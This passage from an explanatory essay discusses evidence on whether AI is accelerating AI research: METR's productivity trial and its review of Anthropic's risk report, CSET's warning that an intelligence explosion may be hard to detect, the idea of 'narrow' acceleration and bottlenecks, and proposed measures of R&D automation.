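Staff estimates of their own productivity may be unreliable. In a 2025 METR trial, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although the programmers believed they had worked faster. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and because of how the company had framed the questions. But METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI will greatly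 accelerate research before automating all of it. Waiting for full automation could therefore mean missing the start of an acceleration.

Public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up the development of AI, as Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself*. In one such test, AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of the published results in 2024 to nearly all of them fifteen months later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in *When AI Builds AI* that almost all of the useful evidence comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

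Even an acceleration inside the laboratories might not spread far. AI improves fastest at tasks whose results a machine can check, such as writing code or proving theorems. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which algorithms improve faster and faster while abilities that matter more to the wider economy lag behind. They also expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part limits progress. For example, if two stages of a computation use equal computing power and AI nearly eliminates what one of them uses, the total falls by about half, and further improvements to that stage will help little. An explosion in the first sense would not by itself produce the medicine or cheap housing that Kurzweil predicts.

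Better measurements are possible. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies track, among other things, how much of their research budget goes to capital instead of labour. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how quickly algorithms improve inside the companies and what share of technical advances AI produces. The ideal experiment would randomly vary research teams' staff and computing power, but it would be expensive. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling only the researchers would help little, that would support More's view that fast minds must wait for their experiments.
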